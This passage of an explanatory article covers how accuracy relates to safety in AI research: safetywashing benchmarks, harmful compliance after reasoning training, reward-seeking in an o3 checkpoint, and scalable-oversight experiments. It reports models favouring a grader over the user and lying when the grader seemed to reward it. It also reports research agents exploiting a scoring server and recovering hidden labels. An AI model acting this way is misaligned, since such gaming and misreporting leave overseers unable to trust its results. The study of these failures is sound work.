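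| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. They call it safetywashing when developers present a gain in capability as progress on safety. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can identify the expected moral judgement, which is largely a matter of knowledge. It doesn't test whether the model acts on that judgement. Tests of behaviour gave very different results, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy. On WMDP, higher accuracy counts against safety by design, because each correct answer is evidence of dangerous knowledge.

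Small differences in a benchmark's design can reverse its correlation with capability. On the bias benchmark BBQ, that correlation was 0.77 for questions whose text gives the answer but −0.37 for those whose text doesn't. The choice of metric also matters. Ranking models by Brier score largely reproduced their accuracy ranking (a correlation of 0.96), while calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score can still be informative when accuracy stays nearly constant, as it did in the experiments by Damani and colleagues.

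These correlations are based on 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier, and some may have changed with later safety training. Because they compare different models, they also can't show how training a single model on correctness affects its safety.

### Harmful compliance after training on correctness

Studies that compare the same model before and after training disagree about the effect on safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after RLVR on mathematics or code. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions, raised it by 24.8 points.

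The average hides differences between models. The next table shows the share of harmful responses on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% or 38.0%, depending on the algorithm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics), 14.9% (code) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |

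Only the mathematics model improved, and it had complied with most of the harmful prompts at first. The 32-billion-parameter model, initially the safest, got worse by almost four standard errors. It still did much better than two versions of the same model trained on written solutions, which gave harmful responses to 27.5% and 50.3% of the prompts. RLVR seems much less damaging than supervised fine-tuning, but these figures don't show that it is harmless.

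Cho and colleagues also prove that safety on a prompt stays the same if success and safety are unrelated among the model's possible responses to it. The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for mathematics and for harmful requests, so training on one can affect the other in ways the theorem doesn't cover. Their more general bound limits the change in the safety rate to the square root of the χ² divergence. This bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1, because a rate can't change by more than 1.

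*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that compliance with harmful requests rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95% after harmless reasoning training, including in models trained only with reinforcement learning. Adding a small amount of safety data largely prevented this. The two studies used different prompts and judges and mostly different models, which may explain why their results differ so much. In both, the training aimed only at reasoning, and the resulting gain in accuracy doesn't show whether a particular model still refuses harmful requests.

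### What the user asked for and what the grader wants

On a mathematics benchmark, the answer the user wants is also the one the grader marks correct. A model that tries to help the user and one that tries to score well with the grader will both give that answer, so we cannot tell them apart with any number of such questions.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found a case where the user's request conflicted with what a grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of a model, saved late in training, that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray technical data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

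The researchers define reward-seeking as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal this, because the model can act on such a belief without mentioning it, so they instead changed the belief and checked whether the behaviour changed.

1. They wrote synthetic documents, in the style of news articles, papers and textbooks, that described the preferences of fictional graders and of another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership.
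2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code, list comprehensions, and the other party preferred for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and −100 for one that always follows the other party. Giving the parties opposing preferences matters because a model might otherwise infer that the user shares the grader's taste, and write list comprehensions to please the user.

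Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from a run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps stayed small in comparisons without a grader, such as between the user and OpenAI's leadership.

The method also gave the expected results on models whose behaviour was known. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit them less thoroughly.

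Honesty also depended on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish its task without it. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended strongly on whether the documents had described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint's depended on this much less. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. A good score on an honesty test may therefore mean only that the model believed the grader rewarded honesty.

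These results come from one training run at one company, and the checkpoints were not the released o3. They show that reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate right-or-wrong grading as the cause. Evidence on ordinary instruction following is mixed. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning training made models worse at following instructions in long responses, and another in which RLVR made them better at following precise instructions.

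### Claims that need a separate measure

| Claim about a method | Is accuracy enough? | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|
| It gets more questions of this type right | Yes, if the grading is sound | Nothing further |
| It gives fewer wrong answers | Only if the model answers every question | Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately |
| Its stated confidence can be trusted | No | Calibration error on the same questions |
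| It leaves refusals of harmful requests intact | No | Responses to harmful and harmless requests, before and after |
| It makes the model do what the user intends | No | Tasks on which the user and the grader want different things |

Counting abstentions takes almost no extra work, because the experimenter already has the responses. Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer, which the model can state in the same response. Measuring safety takes more work. It requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The prompt sets also have to be large enough. The smallest one that Cho and colleagues used had 40 prompts, so each harmful response would add 2.5 percentage points to the rate.

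## Accuracy as hidden truth in oversight experiments

Future AI systems may do work that nobody can check, such as writing a program too long and complicated for anyone to review. Scalable oversight is the study of how people could still supervise such systems. Its experiments need correct answers that the experimenter has and the overseer lacks, and a benchmark supplies them. The overseer has to judge or train a more capable model without seeing the answer key, which the experimenter then uses to count how often the outcome was right. Accuracy is still used only as a measure, but correctness on the benchmark now stands in for a truth that humans could not check.

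### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. It uses a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used answer keys in place of the experts. Five people answered MMLU questions. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30. Both groups could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters, which was often wrong.

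| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants scored higher with the model's help than they or the model did alone. Each human score is based on only 100 questions, but the 18-point gain on MMLU is almost three standard errors, even under the cautious assumption that having several people answer the same question adds no information.

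The answer key also revealed mistakes that the participants could not have noticed. On 84 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims from the model because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

The answer key was only partly hidden. Participants saw the right answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, so they probably learned little from this. But seeing the answers spared them a central difficulty of real oversight, which is deciding without any answers whether a method is reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% without help. The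 design requires participants who need the model's help, but these exclusions make it harder to observe cases where that help fails.

### Debate before a judge who lacks the answer

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also used QuALITY in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but they kept the story from the judge. The debaters could read and quote it, and a tool marked genuine quotes. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. For comparison, some judges heard from a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

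| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (published estimate) |

Without seeing any arguments, the model scored 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests it had not memorised them. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both models and people, so a model was a fair stand-in for a human judge in this experiment.

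Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and choosing the one a judge would probably find most convincing, which requires no answer key. As persuasiveness increased, judges' accuracy rose in debates but fell when they heard from only one consultant. The fall is an example of overoptimising for the judge's approval, which only the hidden answer key could reveal.

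Some of debate's advantage may simply come from debaters giving the judge parts of a text it hadn't seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with consultancy on a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than consultancy but not clearly better than letting the judge answer unaided, and the paper acknowledges that a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat.

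Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the judge hear only the solver's side, and made no clear difference for the other two. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds had no measurable effect.

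The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on five pairs. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate. However, testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires an answer key, so nobody could do it directly on the tasks debate is meant for.

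A direct comparison of human and model judges in October 2026 was less favourable to models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a clear improvement but still not far above guessing. A single consultant made no significant difference.

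Model judges mostly showed no comparable gain. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. These two models knew most of the answers before the debate, so the answer key was hardly hidden from them. This can't fully explain the result, because the researchers also tried much smaller models and several ways of making a model start from the false belief. A model can apparently replace a human judge when neither has any way of knowing the answer, as with the unseen stories, but less well when both start with their own beliefs.

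### Training on a weaker model's labels

Assistance and debate are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead asked how much a strong model could learn from an overseer who stays weak. They trained three models.

1. A small model learns the task from correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, making many mistakes.
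2. A large model trains on the weak supervisor's labels and never sees the correct ones.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, estimates the best that the large model could do.

The large model may do better than its supervisor because it probably already has the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels may be enough to indicate which task to apply it to.

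The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this works:

PGR = (accuracy after weak supervision − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the weak labels. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the large model had only matched its supervisor, and 1 if weak labels had worked as well as correct ones.

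Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For reward models that predict which chat response people prefer, PGR was only about 0.1. This task is the closest of the three to ordinary alignment work.

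Plain training on weak labels also teaches the student some of the supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

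Even slight access to the correct labels can distort such results. For large students, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they began to copy the supervisor's errors. On the language benchmarks, using the correct labels to decide when to stop training gave a PGR about 0.10 higher than using the weak labels. Burns and colleagues did not count this as a valid method, but they did check their methods against the correct labels many times during development. To limit the effect, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

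### Why PGR is unstable when the gap is small

PGR divides by the difference in accuracy between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. When that difference is small, a small error in any of the three accuracies has a large effect on PGR.

| Weak accuracy | Strong ceiling | After weak supervision | PGR | PGR if the last accuracy were one point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
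| 75% | 80% | 78.75% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 78% | 80% | 79.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. This error alone makes the PGR uncertain by about 0.06 in the first row and about 0.6 in the last. The ceiling has a similar error. If the ceiling in the last row were measured at 79% instead of 80%, the PGR would be 1.5, which would suggest that weak labels were better than correct ones. At 77.5%, the PGR would be −3.

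The same PGR can also represent very different gains in accuracy, such as 15 points in the first row and 1.5 in the last. An experimenter should therefore report all three accuracies along with the ratio, and choose two models that are far apart in accuracy. Averaging PGR over several tasks needs care, because one task with a tiny gap can dominate the average.

### Nine agents and a hidden test set

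In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student, partly because the gap between them was large. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

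Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97, so the student did almost as well as one trained on the correct labels.

The agents never had the labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The labels were therefore hidden from the supervisor and the student, but only partly hidden from the agents designing the methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The PGR of 0.97 is the best of many scored attempts, so it is probably somewhat too high, although luck alone could hardly explain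 a rise from 0.23.

Testing the methods on new tasks gives a better idea of how good they were. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the most effective method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained ability, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics.

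Anthropic disqualified some of the agents' entries. On mathematics and code, some agents skipped the weak supervisor and found the labels through patterns in the data or by running the programs. Others exploited the scoring server to pick out lucky runs or recover some of the hidden labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low. The shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the harder test questions that were meant to expose them, so a high PGR on new questions of the same kind did not prove that a method was valid.

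### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. If the technical report is right, nobody has published a test of the 0.97 method on a production model.

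The method in the technical report estimates which of the weak supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them using the strong model's preferences, which it gets by asking the untrained strong model to choose between responses A and B. On Anthropic's production data, these preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter answer, with no reasoning first.

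Anthropic likewise attributes the result partly to an early trial of a single idea with a simple scoring method. It also says more generally that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they work with, and it recommends giving them several datasets during the search. Both explanations fit the evidence. Retrying the method with a better way of asking would help to distinguish them, because a method that merely suited the small Qwen models should still fail.

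### Separate tests in the August follow-up

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, relied much less on a single score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents were more capable than the models they trained, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment, and the rules forbade the agents to use their own answers as training data.

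The score resembles PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect result instead of a trained model's accuracy. If a model behaves well in 40% of test cases before training and 70% after, it has closed (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 50% of the gap. For each kind of behaviour, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. Neglecting one benchmark lowers this mean sharply. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%. The best methods scored between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking).

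Chen and colleagues then checked these gains in three other ways:

- For each kind of behaviour, they kept back one benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The top method improved on the untrained model on all ten.
- They audited the trained models with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations of several turns in which a model might misbehave. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.
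- They applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted.

Petri provides the cleanest evidence, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to audit. In an extra experiment, where the agents had to propose more novel methods, scores on the benchmarks they were optimising were as good as before or better. The audit found differences that those benchmarks missed, as the new method was much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

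Accuracy had a smaller part in this study, as a check that training had not damaged certain abilities rather than as the goal. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval. Anthropic notes that accepted methods may still have harmed abilities that nobody measured. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance.

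The larger models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters, so the tests don't show that the methods would have worked on a production model. The researchers did have Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent in that trial was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65%, unlike the results for the small models, is not supported by a separate audit.

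### The case for the hidden-key analogy

The argument for these experiments is that an overseer who doesn't know the answer is in the same position whether or not anyone else knows it. A method that works without showing the overseer the answer key has to get the truth from another source, such as the strong model's own knowledge or the weaknesses one debater exposes in the other's argument. That source might also work when no key exists. Because the experimenter has the key, they can find out which methods fail before people depend on them.

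The weak-to-strong version also has practical advantages. It needs no human participants, works with any two models of different ability and gives results quickly. The nine agents could not have tested so many ideas if each idea had needed a panel of people.

Burns and colleagues think their setup probably makes the problem look easier than it will be, which would make failures more informative than successes. Failures aren't more informative in all oversight experiments, however. A researcher who had tested debate only on the model judges used by Carro and colleagues would have concluded that it rarely helps, although it helped people.

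### What the strong model already knows

A strong model may do well under weak supervision because it learned the answers from human writing. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's training data contained questions similar to those in one of their science benchmarks. For the largest models, showing five solved examples in the prompt often worked about as well as training on correct labels, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to bring out. Nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability, so a future model's knowledge of them may be much harder to bring out.

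An image experiment is evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on the student having seen the answers. The supervisor, AlexNet, is an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The students were DINO models, which had learned from pictures without labels. One reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42. However, people chose the categories, which differ visibly in the pictures, and a fact that no human has discovered may not stand out as clearly.

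The April study also suggests that supervision works less well when the strong model doesn't already have a good answer, which is the situation oversight research most needs to understand. The second-best method failed on code, where the student's untrained predictions were poor, and the method tried on Sonnet 4 failed where the model's untrained preferences were weak.

### How the supervisor goes wrong

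The type of mistake a supervisor makes can matter as much as the number. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If its mistakes are random, a student can't predict them, so the best it can do is learn the real pattern, which is always right and matches 70% of the labels. If the supervisor instead gets every long question wrong and every short one right, a student that learns to do the same matches all the labels but answers only 70% of the questions correctly. In both cases, training rewards agreement with the labels. With a ceiling of 100% accuracy, the first student has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1 and the second has a PGR of 0.

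Burns and colleagues confirmed that this matters in practice by creating sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The resulting PGRs varied widely. In an extreme test, they added the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, which made copying it trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses mathematical analysis to reach a compatible conclusion, that the student's performance is limited by its supervisor's accuracy and calibration and by how closely the student fits the supervisor's labels.

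Human mistakes may be closer to the extreme test than to random noise. Language models learn from so much human writing that a capable one could be very good at predicting what a person would wrongly believe. They aren't trained in the same way to predict a small model's errors. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. With human supervisors, larger students might copy more, and methods that look better as models grow could then get worse.

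### Questions that come with a key

Accuracy can only be measured on questions that somebody has been able to answer. Khan and colleagues selected questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the right answer and found it unambiguous. This makes the measurement reliable, but it leaves out questions on which careful people disagree, where an overseer would most want help.

Such questions may also be easier to supervise. A critic can refute a faulty program with one input that makes it fail, and even a weak judge can check the failure. No single observation refutes a bad research plan in the same way. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result would apply to tasks that a program can't verify.

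Comparisons between tasks give mixed evidence on this point. In the 2023 study, PGR was much lower for people's preferences than for language benchmarks with definite answers. In the April study, most of the existing methods scored around 0.2 on chat preferences, mathematics and code. But the preference data also had a label for every pair of responses, so neither study tested a task without an answer key.

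Burns and colleagues propose checking the analogy by having people with limited knowledge, such as nine-year-olds, supervise today's strongest models. This would replace artificial mistakes with human ones, although the strong model would still have learned the answers. Questions about future events would avoid that problem, since nobody could have written the answers down, and the outcomes would later provide an answer key. Chance affects the outcomes, so the experiment would need many questions, and researchers would have to wait for the answers.
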